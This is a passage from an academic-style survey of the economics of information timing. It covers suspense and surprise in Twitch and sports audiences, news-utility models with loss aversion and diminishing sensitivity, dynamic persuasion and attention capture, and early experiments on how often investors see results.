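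The model applies best to outcomes that people care about moderately. Someone with no interest in the outcome feels little suspense, and someone waiting for the result of an operation does not want any.

### Viewers on Twitch

In *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, Simonov, Ursu and Zheng (2022) tested the theory on Twitch, a video game streaming platform. They studied 104 professional games of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game in which two teams of five compete to be the first to win 16 rounds. The games had 2,712 rounds in regular time, and for most of those rounds the researchers could see how many registered viewers joined and left.

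They estimated each team's chance of winning from the scores of 35,195 other games rather than asking viewers what they believed. A team trailing 3–6, for example, goes on to win 29.5 percent of the time. If it wins the next round, its chance rises to 35.7 percent, and if it loses, the chance falls to 22.9 percent. Suspense at that score, calculated from the squared changes for both teams, is about 0.09, which is also the median for all rounds.

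The researchers then compared games at the same stage, allowing for fixed differences between games. After 20 rounds, for example, one game might be tied at 10–10 and another almost decided at 6–14. An increase of one standard deviation in suspense raised a viewer's chance of staying for the next round by 0.27 percentage points, from an average of 95.3 percent. Surprise had no detectable effect, and the main estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one estimated for suspense.

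Simonov and colleagues checked whether advertising or word of mouth explained the result by looking at people deciding whether to join a stream, who could not see the score. If either explained it, suspense should have attracted new viewers as well as keeping existing ones. They found no sign that suspense attracted new viewers.

The effect on each decision is small, but it accumulates. For games that lasted 30 rounds, their model predicts audience growth of 101 percent in the most suspenseful game and 79 percent in the least. The difference is about 9 percent of the range of audience growth they observed in games of that length. Viewers who joined after the start responded more (a gain of 0.59 percentage points) than those who had watched from the beginning (0.13 points).

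Simonov and colleagues also used the model to estimate the effect of a rule change. In May 2019 the game's developer, Valve, began giving more money for weapons to teams that won a round after losing several. This made comebacks easier and raised suspense by 6.3 percent per round and 7.6 percent per game. The model predicts a 4.1 percent larger audience overall, with nearly all of the gain in the later rounds. The audience gain is simulated because the researchers had no audience data from before the change. The new rule also changed the teams' chances of winning rounds and made games slightly longer, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of disclosure.

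Showing people the score before they join a stream would be a purer case of disclosure, because the game would stay the same. The model predicts this would increase the audience by 1.3 percent. This prediction assumes that people choosing a stream would respond to suspense as strongly as people already watching, and it does not account for competition between streams.

### Where the other field tests disagree

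Television audiences for traditional sports also respond to suspense. *Entertainment Demand from Expectations* (Kaplan and Zorrilla, 2022) found that an extra standard deviation of suspense increased the audience by 2.5 to 2.9 percent in two seasons of American professional basketball. *UNSCRIPTED DRAMA* (Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues, 2020) found that suspense affected audiences for English Premier League football, and *The importance of suspense and surprise in entertainment demand* (Bizzozero, Flepp and Franck, 2016) found the same for 80 men's singles matches at Wimbledon.

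The evidence on surprise is mixed. At Wimbledon, an extra standard deviation of surprise added 2,630 viewers per minute, compared with 1,260 for suspense. In the Premier League, surprise had a much smaller effect than suspense. Kaplan and Zorrilla found no effect of surprise in basketball, although an earlier analysis by Kaplan had found one. *Suspense and Surprise in European Football* (Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson, 2025) describes the field studies as consistently finding that both suspense and surprise matter, but the Twitch and basketball results contradict this.

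The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers measured. The total audience at any moment depends on earlier events as well as current ones, so a study of totals can mix up their effects. Simonov and colleagues found a weak positive association between surprise and total viewers in their own data, but it disappeared when they looked at decisions to stay.

Kaplan and Zorrilla prove that suspense, measured as a variance, equals the expected value of the next surprise, measured as a squared distance. A viewer who enjoys surprises should therefore decide whether to stay based on suspense, because the last surprise is already over. If viewers decide this way, the Twitch result is compatible with their enjoying surprise.

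Studies that measure people's reactions after a game do find that surprise matters, but not always in the same direction. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SURPRISE! and When to Schedule It*, asked people to rate matches they had watched at a major tournament of the video game League of Legends. The amount of surprise at the end of a match was the main predictor of its rating. Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs That Entertain*, studied people who play the game themselves, recording across 2.8 million matches whether each player started another match within an hour. Players were more likely to do so after more suspenseful matches, especially if they had lost, but less likely after more surprising ones. Players have a stake in one side, so a surprise can mean that they are losing a match they expected to win.

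Organisers can also face a trade-off between suspense and surprise. Flepp and colleagues simulated football matches between equal teams and found that suspense peaks when each team can expect to score only half a goal, while surprise keeps rising with the number of goals. In more than 25,000 real matches from Europe's top leagues, average surprise was within the range for evenly matched teams, but average suspense was below its range, mainly because of matches involving the strongest clubs.

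Gandhi and colleagues then searched for the version of League of Legends that would keep people playing the most. They scored possible belief paths using their estimates and improved the paths with an evolutionary algorithm. The best design revealed more in the first five minutes and less later. Their model predicts that it would increase continued play by 43 percent of the gap between winners and losers, though this too is a simulation, not a test on players.

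## Good and bad news as gains and losses

In Ely and colleagues' model of surprise, the audience enjoys a fall in one side's chances as much as an equal rise, but someone waiting for a job offer does not enjoy bad news as much as good news. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2009) modelled a person who feels a gain when her expectations about her future consumption improve and a loss when they get worse. These feelings are her *news utility*.

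The model takes two assumptions from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. *Loss aversion* means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. *Diminishing sensitivity* means that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less, so two separate gains of 0.25 please more than one gain of 0.5. Kőszegi and Rabin allow for both, but their results about information use only loss aversion.

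Suppose an agent may win a prize worth 1, and let $p_t$ be the probability it assigns at date $t$ to winning. A message that changes this probability gives the agent news utility of $\mu(p_t - p_{t-1})$, where $\mu$ is positive for gains and negative for losses. The agent's welfare is the sum of these amounts, plus the prize if it wins.

### Why loss aversion alone favours one message

With loss aversion and no diminishing sensitivity, a gain of $x$ is worth $x$ and a loss of $x$ costs $\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is above 1. A Bayesian agent's expected change in belief is zero, so its average rise equals its average fall, and each is half of the average movement. The expected news utility of any message is therefore

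$$-\frac{\lambda-1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\,|p_t-p_{t-1}|$$

A disclosure plan lowers the agent's expected utility by an amount that depends only on how far the belief moves in total. One-shot resolution moves it the least, because a plan with several steps sometimes raises the belief and then lowers it again. From an even prior with $\lambda = 2$, one-shot resolution lowers expected utility by 0.25. Ely and colleagues' surprise plan moves the belief by about 4 in total over a hundred periods, so it would lower this agent's expected utility by about 2, twice the value of the prize.

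Dillenberger's agents also prefer one-shot resolution, but they don't care when it happens. Kőszegi and Rabin give news about distant consumption a lower weight, $\gamma$, which makes early news less painful. In their example, an agent will consume either 0 or 1 tomorrow, with equal probability, and can see a signal today that is correct with probability $q$. It wants the signal only if $\gamma < 2q-1$. Any $\gamma$ below 1 is enough if the signal is always correct, but $\gamma$ must be below one half if the signal is correct three quarters of the time. A sender that wants this agent to look early must therefore offer a fairly accurate signal.

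An agent that has just received other news is an exception. If its belief has fallen by 0.3, it welcomes any further message that arrives at the same time and can move the belief by less than 0.3. The extra message can make the loss larger or smaller but can't turn it into a gain, so loss aversion doesn't affect how the agent values the message, and the agent has less to learn later. An investor who would rather not see a minor report alone may be glad to read it alongside a major one.

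Taken literally, the model implies that an endless stream of tiny news items would make someone infinitely miserable. Yet many investors check their portfolios every day and many fans follow live scores, as Kőszegi and Rabin point out. They suggest that expectations adjust more slowly than the model assumes, that people ignore many small items, and that some people enjoy following a game.

### Splitting good news and lumping bad news

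Duraj and He (2024), in *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*, worked out the effect of adding diminishing sensitivity. A convenient example is the square root, where a gain of $x$ is worth $\sqrt{x}$ and a loss of $x$ is worth $-\lambda\sqrt{x}$. We start without loss aversion, so $\lambda = 1$.

Suppose the agent has an even chance of winning and there are two periods. If it learns the result in one message, it gains or loses $\sqrt{0.5}$ with equal probability, so its expected news utility is 0.

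Now suppose that good news comes in two steps and bad news comes all at once. The first message moves the belief to 0.75 with probability 2/3 and to 0 with probability 1/3. If the belief is 0.75, the second message reveals the result. The agent follows one of these paths:

- It wins, with probability 1/2. Its belief goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1, and its news utility is $\sqrt{0.25}+\sqrt{0.25}=1$.
- It learns in the first period that it has lost, with probability 1/3. Its news utility is $-\sqrt{0.5}=-0.71$.
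- It hears good news and then learns that it has lost, with probability 1/6. Its news utility is $\sqrt{0.25}-\sqrt{0.75}=-0.37$.

The average is about 0.20. If bad news comes in two steps and good news all at once, every gain becomes an equal loss, so the average is about −0.20.

| Disclosure plan | Belief after first message | Loss aversion only, $\lambda=2$ | Square root, $\lambda=1$ | Square root, $\lambda=2$ |
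|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0 or 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Good news in steps | 0 or 3/4 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Bad news in steps | 1/4 or 1 | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.79 |
| Both in steps | 1/4 or 3/4 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.55 |

The last plan is the gradual tree from the Saturday prize example. Without loss aversion, the agent values this plan exactly as much as one-shot resolution, so it is indifferent to instalments as such. It does care about the *skewness* of the news, meaning whether the good or the bad news comes in smaller pieces.

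The agent that receives good news in steps is better off even when its hopes turn out to be false. The initial rise in its belief adds 0.5 to its utility. Its belief then falls by 0.75 instead of 0.5, but the extra fall lowers its utility by only 0.16, because the agent is less sensitive to further losses when the loss is already large.

Duraj and He prove this ranking for any number of periods, any prior, and any $\mu$ with diminishing sensitivity. Giving bad news in steps and good news all at once is worse than one-shot resolution, with or without loss aversion. Giving good news in steps and bad news all at once is better than one-shot resolution if the agent has no loss aversion, and each such plan remains better if loss aversion is weak enough. In the square-root example, the plan in the table beats one-shot resolution until $\lambda$ reaches about 8.7. Experiments on skewed information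 have had mixed results.

### What this does to a choice

A sender can use these differences to change whether the agent accepts a gamble. Suppose the agent chooses before it has formed any expectations, so a sure amount brings no news. Without loss aversion, the even gamble is worth its average payoff of 0.5 plus its news utility, which comes to 0.70 with good news in steps, 0.50 with one-shot resolution and 0.30 with bad news in steps. The agent would give up a sure 0.6 for the gamble only under the plan that delivers good news in steps. It would prefer a sure 0.4 to the gamble if the plan delivered bad news in steps.

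Duraj and He show that a sufficiently loss-averse agent refuses a free lottery ticket, because it expects the disappointment to outweigh the prize. If $\lambda = 2.5$, a free even chance of the prize is worth −0.03 with one-shot resolution, so the agent turns it down. If good news arrives in steps, the chance is worth 0.13, so the agent takes it.

### Two sides of the same event

Duraj and He give the example of a televised debate in which candidate A loses if she makes a single gaffe and wins otherwise. Each minute without a gaffe is a little good news for her supporters and a little bad news for her opponent's. A gaffe settles the result at once. A's supporter watches live, provided he isn't too loss-averse, while her opponent's supporter prefers to read the result the next morning. The example shows that two people with the same $\mu$ can choose opposite ways of following an event because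 they want different outcomes.

The two-period figures fit this case exactly if candidate A has a 2/3 chance of getting through the first half without a gaffe and a 3/4 chance of getting through the second. Without loss aversion, watching is worth 0.20 to her supporter and −0.20 to her opponent's supporter. Reading the result afterwards is worth 0 to both.

Duraj and He prove that the main rival models can't produce this reversal. Both supporters avoid the live broadcast if they have loss aversion without diminishing sensitivity, and both watch it if they enjoy suspense or surprise. They also share the same preference in a model of hope and dread where utility is concave in the belief.

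*Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, Duraj and He's earlier working paper, describes a job applicant called Ann who faces the less pleasant side of such an event. The firm will send any rejection on Friday, but an offer could come on any weekday. Every day without an email is therefore bad news. Ann sets up a filter that holds back the firm's emails until five o'clock on Friday. (In the published article, she becomes a student who has applied to a summer programme.)

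Suppose Ann has an even chance of the job, and an offer is equally likely to come on each of the five days. If she hears nothing, her probability of getting it falls from 0.5 to 0.44 on Monday, then to 0.38, 0.29, 0.17 and finally 0. With square-root news utility and no loss aversion, these disappointments reduce her news utility by 1.55 in total, compared with 0.71 if she learns of the rejection all at once. Including the weeks when she gets the job, her expected news utility is −0.64 without the filter and 0 with it. She would therefore give up something worth nearly two thirds of the job's value to delay her email, although the delay can't affect the firm's decision.

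The working paper also gives the opposite case. Bob's relative is in quarantine and will fall ill during the week if she is infected. Bob usually phones her once a week but switches to daily calls, because each healthy day is a small piece of good news.

The same logic applies to a game show producer choosing between two formats. In the first, a contestant must win all five easy rounds, with a probability of about 0.87 of winning each. In the second, she needs to win only one of five hard rounds, with a probability of about 0.13 of winning each. Her overall chance is one half either way, and the formats create equal amounts of suspense and surprise. But viewers who want her to win get good news gradually in the first format and bad news gradually in the second. According to the working paper, most game shows are closer to the first format.

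### The best plan for a committed sender

Suppose a well-meaning sender wants to maximise the receiver's news utility and can commit to a plan. Ideally, she would deliver any bad news on the first day and spread good news evenly over all the days, but this is impossible with a Bayesian receiver. If he knew that bad news always came on the first day, he would infer from its absence that the outcome was good, and later messages would give him no pleasure. To keep some good news for later, she must sometimes give him hope when the outcome will be bad.

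*Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* finds the sender's best plan by working backwards with concave envelopes. For the last date she can speak, she plots the receiver's news utility from moving to each possible belief, plus the news utility he can expect when he learns the truth. The height of the envelope at his current belief is the most she can give him from then on. She adds this value to the plot for the date before and repeats. Unlike the prosecutor's plot, hers changes shape with the receiver's current belief, because his pleasure depends on the belief he moves from. With two possible outcomes, she never needs more than two messages on any date.

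The working paper solves an example with five periods, an even prior, square-root news utility and $\lambda = 1.5$. As long as the receiver hears no bad news, his belief rises in growing steps, to about 0.56, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.83 after the first four periods, and in the last period he learns that he has won.

Bad news arrives with probability of about 0.1 in each period and takes the belief straight to 0, so the plan is almost exactly Ann's week with the good and bad outcomes swapped. The receiver's expected news utility is about 0.44, compared with −0.18 for one-shot resolution. A sender who can spread her messages over several periods can therefore make waiting pleasant on average, even for a moderately loss-averse receiver.

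How far the first good message should raise the receiver's belief depends on loss aversion. The working paper gives an exact answer for two periods when $\mu$ is quadratic, with a gain of $x$ worth $a x - b x^2$ and a loss of $x$ costing $a' x - b' x^2$. The gap $a'-a$ measures loss aversion for small changes, and $b+b'$ measures diminishing sensitivity. If their ratio $c = (a'-a)/(b+b')$ is below 1, one-shot resolution isn't optimal, and the best first step from a prior $p_0$ is the belief $p$ that solves

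$$c\,p_0 - p_0^2 = (1+c)\,p^2 - 2p^3$$

When $c$ is 0.5, the best first step raises the receiver's belief to 0.75 from a prior of 0.5 and to about 0.71 from a prior of 0.1. The step from 0.1 is much larger, but it happens only about 14 percent of the time. The receiver with the lower prior will probably lose, and a loss-averse person suffers more from many small false hopes than from a few large ones. The best first step is larger when the receiver is more loss averse and smaller when his sensitivity diminishes faster.

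In an extension where a third party may leak the truth in any period, the receiver's highest attainable news utility falls as leaks become more likely, because the sender has less time to spread out the good news.

The published article leaves out this analysis of the committed sender and considers only two outcomes. It keeps the working paper's main conclusions and strengthens the ranking of plans. The working paper showed that gradual good news beats one-shot resolution in events like the debate, and that under certain conditions at least one plan that gives good news gradually beats it more generally. The article shows that all such plans beat one-shot resolution when the agent has no loss aversion.

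Only the working paper includes a result for Kőszegi and Rabin's main model, which compares the old and new distributions of outcomes percentile by percentile. Duraj and He instead compare the distributions' averages. With two outcomes, diminishing sensitivity has no effect in the percentile model, because a change in the odds only changes how many percentiles move from losing to winning. With three or more outcomes, diminishing sensitivity to gains is enough to make one-shot resolution suboptimal in the percentile model too, however loss-averse the agent is.

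### Why a kind sender gives false hope

Suppose the sender can't commit and can't prove what she says. She knows the result, the receiver will learn it in the second period, and she still wants only to maximise his news utility. With an even prior and no loss aversion, telling a receiver that he has lost gives him −0.71. If he would believe a hopeful message that raised his belief that he has won to 0.75, sending it would give him 0.5 now and −0.87 later. The total of −0.37 is better for him than −0.71, so she would lie.

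The receiver knows this, so he ignores her hopeful messages. Duraj and He prove that without loss aversion this happens however many periods there are. On the last day when the sender could speak, she would always give false hope, so nothing she says then can improve on waiting for the truth. The day before effectively becomes the last day, and the same argument applies back to the start. The receiver gets the same news utility as if she had said nothing, which is 0 in this example. A committed sender could give him about 0.21 by first raising his belief to about 0.66.

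Communication fails here even though both sides want the same thing. According to the working paper, this is because the receiver bases his beliefs on the evidence, while the sender would like him to hold whichever beliefs give him the most pleasure. Kőszegi's doctor has a similar problem, but she can still convey some information.

The problem doesn't arise for a receiver who has loss aversion without diminishing sensitivity. It is best for him to learn everything at once, and the sender can arrange this by saying nothing until the truth comes out.

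### How loss aversion restores trust

Loss aversion makes false hope more costly, because the receiver falls further when he learns the truth. If it is strong enough, the sender no longer gains by lying. A hopeful message that raises the belief from $p$ to $x$ is credible when she is indifferent, in the bad state, between sending it and telling the truth:

$$\mu(x-p)+\mu(-x)=\mu(-p)$$

In the bad state, the sender must be indifferent between sending the hopeful message and not sending it, because she has to do each some of the time. If she never sent it in that state, the receiver would know he had won whenever he got it, and if she always sent it, he would learn nothing from it.

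With square-root news utility and an even prior, the solution is

$$x=\frac12\left(\frac{\lambda^2+1}{\lambda^2-1}\right)^2$$

This is below 1 only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41. At $\lambda = 3$ the hopeful message raises the belief to 0.78. The sender always sends it when the receiver has won, and 28 percent of the time when the receiver has lost. In this example, the working paper's general condition rules out communication only for $\lambda$ up to $\sqrt2$, but its calculations put the first informative equilibrium at 2.41, a threshold the published article proves.

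The table compares the best equilibrium without commitment with the best two-step plan for good news that a committed sender could use:

| Loss aversion, $\lambda$ | Belief after a credible hopeful message | News utility without commitment | News utility with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0.21 |
| 2.4 | None | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −0.56 | −0.55 |
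| 4 | 0.64 | −0.93 | −0.92 |

If the sender can commit, a more loss-averse receiver is always worse off. Without commitment, the receiver with $\lambda = 2.5$ does better than the one with $\lambda = 2.4$, because he can trust the sender enough to enjoy good news twice. As $\lambda$ rises further, the added pain of bad news outweighs this benefit. In these examples, commitment benefits a highly loss-averse receiver very little.

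If there is time for more messages, each credible piece of good news must usually be larger than the one before. Suppose the sender is indifferent about giving a false hope of 0.1 to a receiver whose belief is 0.4. If his belief were 0.6, the same false hope would please him just as much, but the extra disappointment would hurt him less because he would already face a larger one. She would then prefer to lie, and only a larger false hope would make her indifferent again. Duraj and He prove that the pieces of good news grow for a class of functions that includes the quadratic and the square root with loss aversion.

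In their quadratic example, gains have $a=2$ and $b=1$, and losses have $a'=2.1$ and $b'=0.2$. Each credible belief is then 1.5 times the last one, minus 0.125. From a prior of one third, the longest possible sequence is

$$0.333 \to 0.375 \to 0.438 \to 0.531 \to 0.672 \to 0.883$$

The next step would take the belief above 1, so the sender must then stay silent until the receiver learns the truth. The final move from 0.883 to 1 is smaller than the one before it, which is allowed because the rule about growing steps applies only to what the sender says. She can give this receiver at most five credible pieces of partial good news, however many periods she has.

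## Using the promise of later information as payment

A sender can also hold the attention of an agent that has no intrinsic preference about when uncertainty resolves, provided the agent still has a decision to make. An expected-utility maximiser will wait for information it can use in that decision, and may do what the sender wants in order to get it.

### How long an answer can hold an agent

In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) study a designer, such as a platform that sells advertising, who wants to keep an agent's attention. In their example, the agent has to guess whether a state is 0 or 1, and believes it is 1 with probability 1/3. The agent loses 1 if it guesses wrong and 1/9 for each period it waits. If it guessed 0 immediately, it would be wrong a third of the time, so learning the state for certain is worth 1/3, exactly what it loses by waiting three periods. The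 designer can therefore keep the agent waiting by promising to say nothing for three periods and then reveal the state.

No plan can make the average wait longer, but the designer can make the length of each wait unpredictable. Suppose the designer cares most about a few very long visits. It can give the answer after one period with probability 5/9, mostly when the state is 0, so an agent that hears nothing moves to a belief of one half, where an answer is worth most. The designer then gives the answer with probability 2/9 in each later period. The average wait is still three periods, but about 5 percent of agents wait more than ten.

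Under both plans, the agent does no better on average than if it had guessed at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds for every optimal plan if the designer always wants more attention. The agent does no worse either, because it could have refused to wait.

A promise of information can delay a decision but can't speed it up. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024) point out in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* that an agent can always keep waiting after it receives information. A sender in more of a hurry than the agent therefore gains nothing from spreading its disclosures over time and faces the same problem as in the one-date model.

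### Reports as a reward for past behaviour

In a long relationship, the sender can use information to influence what the agent does as well as how long it waits. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) models a state that changes over time and only the sender sees. For example, a sales office might know the demand for a product while a factory decides how much to make. The factory wants to match demand, but the sales office wants it to exceed demand by a fixed amount $\beta$. The sales office recommends a quantity at each date and permanently stops reporting if the factory ever ignores a recommendation.

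Ball begins with two periods, in which each side loses the square of the distance from its preferred action. Suppose the first report leaves the factory with variance $v$ about current demand. The factory will accept a recommendation that is $b$ above its own estimate if

$$b^2 \le \delta\,(\rho^2 v+\sigma^2)$$

where $\rho$ measures how much of today's demand carries over, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the new change and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the factory's discounted loss from having no report in the second period. A vaguer report today makes tomorrow's report more valuable, so the sales office can demand a larger distortion. However, it also makes today's output less accurate, which hurts both sides.

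Let $\delta$, $\rho$ and $\sigma$ all equal 1, and let $\beta = 3$. If the sales office reports everything unconditionally, the factory matches demand in both periods and the sales office loses 18. If it reports everything today but makes tomorrow's report conditional, it can require a distortion of 1, which reduces its loss to 13. Its best plan is to leave a variance of 1.25 today and require a distortion of 1.5, for a loss of 12.5. If $\beta$ were 1 or less, it could report everything and still get exactly the output it wanted in the first period.

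In the full model, time is continuous and the relationship has no end. Ball proves that when $\beta$ is large, the best plan uses delayed reports. Each recommendation reveals what the state was at some earlier date. The delay and the distortion both shrink over time, and the delay reaches zero at a finite date. From then on, the sender reports the state as it happens and demands a constant distortion.

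The sender still has leverage at that stage because the state will keep changing. If the state has no trend and its yearly change has a standard deviation of 1, then at a discount rate of 4 percent a year the receiver will accept a permanent distortion of up to 5. A sender that wants a distortion no larger than this can get its preferred action from the start without delaying its reports.

This depends on the sender seeing what the receiver does. Otherwise the receiver would match its action to its best estimate of the state, and the sender would do best to reveal everything. The receiver must also be unable to observe its own payoffs, since they would reveal the state.

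Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, models a sender who can commit to both payments and disclosures. The paper shows that there is always an optimal contract in which the sender pays money only after committing to reveal the state at every later date. In Luo's example, based on Uber, a driver first gets limited information about rides. After a random promotion date, the driver sees everything, and the company uses money to encourage the driver to take less attractive rides.

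### A prosecutor who wants late convictions

Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong study a sender that cares about both what the agent chooses and when. The sender could in principle choose among an enormous number of belief paths, but they show that it only has to choose a joint distribution of stopping times $\tau$ and beliefs at those times, $\mu_\tau$. While the agent is meant to wait, the sender can replace all its messages with "continue". The agent then knows less, so stopping early is less attractive. If $U(\mu,t)$ is the agent's payoff from stopping at time $t$ with belief $\mu$, the plan works if, at every time $t$ before the last,

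$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(\mu_\tau,\tau)\mid \tau>t\,]\;\ge\;U\big(\mathbb{E}[\,\mu_\tau\mid\tau>t\,],\,t\big)$$

The left-hand side is what the agent expects if it waits as instructed, and the right-hand side is what it gets by stopping now. The beliefs must also average to the prior.

They apply this to a prosecutor who is paid more for longer trials. For example, suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, as in the one-date example. The jury gains 1 from a correct verdict and loses 0.01 for each day of the trial. The prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction, plus 0.015 for each day of the trial, but only 0.0025 a day from an acquittal.

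The prosecutor begins with the one-date plan, revealing alibis for 40 innocent defendants, and could then get the other 60 convicted. Instead, he keeps looking for alibis and finds them for 1 percent of the remaining defendants each day. Every alibi prevents a wrongful conviction, so another day of evidence is worth 0.01 to the jury, which is exactly what the day costs it. If no alibi appears, the jury's belief in a defendant's guilt rises to $0.5\,e^{0.01t}$ after $t$ days. The prosecutor chooses when to end the search:

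| Day the search ends | Jury's belief when it convicts | Convictions per 100 | Average trial in days | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60.0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 49.1 | 10.9 | 0.641 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 40.2 | 19.8 | 0.653 |
| 69 | 1.00 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.635 |

In each row, the convictions and the average number of days add up to 60, so to lengthen the average trial by a day, the prosecutor must give up one conviction per 100 trials. His best choice is day 40, and Koh and colleagues' conditions imply that no other disclosure plan does better. If delay were worth much more to him after an acquittal, he might do best to search for fingerprints instead, so that convictions would come early and acquittals at the end.

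### When the sender must keep a long promise

A designer who has promised an answer in period three will want to break that promise when period three arrives. The agent can't get back the time it has already spent waiting, so it would be willing to wait again if promised an answer later. The agent would foresee this and not wait in the first place.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show how partial reports can solve the problem. In their guessing example, the designer moves the agent's belief to 7/9 or 2/9 after one period, moves it to 8/9 or 1/9 after two, and gives the answer after three. At a belief of 2/9, the answer is worth 2/9, which equals the cost of waiting the two remaining periods. The two are equal at every step, so the designer can never exploit the agent by making it wait longer for the answer, and it can't take back what it has already revealed. The agent still waits exactly three periods.

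The prosecutor's search for alibis also leaves the jury indifferent at every moment, so he only needs to commit to the evidence for the next instant. Koh and colleagues prove that, with finitely many dates, a sender who fully controls the information can always get the same payoff without long-term promises as with full commitment.

In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Martin Szydlowski, a worker doesn't know whether a task will take one unit of time or two. The task is long with probability 0.8, and a worker who knew it was long would not start. The employer knows which it is and wants as much work as possible. It tells the truth to seven eighths of the workers with long tasks, and they quit. Everyone else then puts the chance of a long task at only 1/3, so they start. By time 0.75, they have so little left that they would finish even a long task, so the employer can tell them the truth.

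When that time comes, however, the employer would rather withhold the information for longer. It can avoid this temptation if, from the start, it gradually reveals which tasks are short, so that the remaining workers slowly realise that theirs are long. Both plans produce the same amount of work.

The result doesn't extend to a sender that is still learning, since it may not yet have the information it needs to release. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) considers a drug company that spreads out its clinical trials to keep a product on the market. The company can raise its profits further by delegating the trials to a third party, because delegating commits it to future testing. Ball's sender needs long-term commitment only when $\beta$ is small, because the receiver then expects more than it could get by disobeying.

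Persuasion can also collapse if evidence takes time to produce. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) discusses a sender who stops experimenting as soon as the receiver is just willing to approve a project. The evidence then has no value to the receiver, so if listening takes effort and he can decide at any time, he decides immediately.

### Choosing only the moment of a truthful report

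Recent models show how much a sender can achieve through timing alone. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025), a sender can blur a stream of evidence and choose when to stop it, with delay becoming increasingly costly. They prove that under every optimal plan, the sender leaves the evidence fully informative and persuades only by choosing when to stop. A drug company in this position would run an honest trial and choose when to end it.

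In Gundogan and Bastopcu's *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion* (2025), a company's prospects switch at random between good and bad. The company's updates must be truthful, but it can send them more often when prospects are good. An investor either believes the latest update until the next one arrives or ignores them all and assumes prospects are bad. The company does best by sending just enough updates in bad times to make them worth following and using the rest of its limited updates in good times.

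For example, suppose bad prospects turn good at a rate of 1 a month and good ones turn bad at a rate of 2, so prospects are good a third of the time. The investor cares equally about being right in both states. By Gundogan and Bastopcu's formula, the company must send updates at a rate of at least 1 a month in bad times. If its budget allows the two update rates to total 10 a month, it sends 9 a month in good times. The investor then thinks prospects are good 60 percent of the time but is right two thirds of the time, as often as if he had ignored every update. As the budget grows, the 60 percent approaches 67 percent, the most a committed sender could achieve in the one-date model with the same prior.

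The investor in this model draws no conclusions from silence. Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026) acknowledge in *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* that a fully Bayesian receiver would, and that this would weaken the sender. In the example, good news normally arrives every three or four days when prospects are good. After about six days without an update, a Bayesian investor would conclude that prospects had probably turned bad.

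### Adding a taste for timing

Suspense can hold an agent's attention even when the information is useless. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best plan for an agent that values only suspense is also a best plan, without long-term commitment, for a matching agent that values only useful answers and has a different waiting cost. Suppose the first agent also has a prior of 1/3 and a waiting cost of 1/9, and feels suspense as in Ely and colleagues' model, with the squared changes summed over both states. Producing 1/9 of suspense each period uses up a variance of only 1/81, out of a total of 4/9, so the designer can hold this agent for 36 periods instead of three. This comparison treats a unit of suspense as worth the same as a correct guess.

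None of these papers models an agent that has a use for the answer, likes suspense, and dislikes uncertainty resolving gradually. The following example is an inference from their separate models, and none of the papers proves it.

An investor can put money into a project that pays 100 dollars or nothing with equal probability, or take a sure 40. On Monday, she can pay a fee to postpone this choice until Friday, when the sender will tell her how the project would turn out. The sender can stay silent until then, or send a partial report on Wednesday that moves her belief to 3/4 or 1/4. The table shows the highest fee she would pay:

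| Investor | Silence until Friday | Partial report on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected winnings | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Counts disappointments double | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| Values a unit of suspense while waiting at 10 dollars | 25.0 | 26.8 |

The investor who maximises expected winnings would get 50 by choosing now and 70 by waiting, so she pays up to 20 to wait, with or without a partial report. The disappointment-averse investor values choosing now at 40 and waiting at 60 if the sender stays silent. A partial report lowers the 60 to 57.7, and the difference is her gradual resolution premium. If the fee is 19 dollars, she waits only if the sender promises silence until Friday. If it is 26 dollars, only the investor who enjoys suspense waits, and only if she will get a partial report.

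Most of what these investors would pay for the answer reflects its usefulness, although a stronger taste for suspense would change that. Commitment may also be more valuable to the sender when an investor dislikes learning the answer gradually. A sender that can't commit may need to give partial reports to make its promise credible, and the disappointment-averse investor would want compensation for receiving them.

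## What experiments show about people's preferences over the timing of information

How much an investor would pay to receive no report, or only a partial one, depends on which model describes her. Economists have tested the models in two ways. In some experiments, they vary how often participants see results and measure how much risk they take. In others, they ask participants how they want to learn the results.

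### How often investors see their results

In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, Gneezy and Potters (1997) gave Dutch students money in each of nine rounds and asked how much of it they wanted to bet. A bet won two and a half times the stake with probability 1/3 and otherwise lost it. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other chose a single bet for three rounds at a time and then saw the three results together. The second group bet more.

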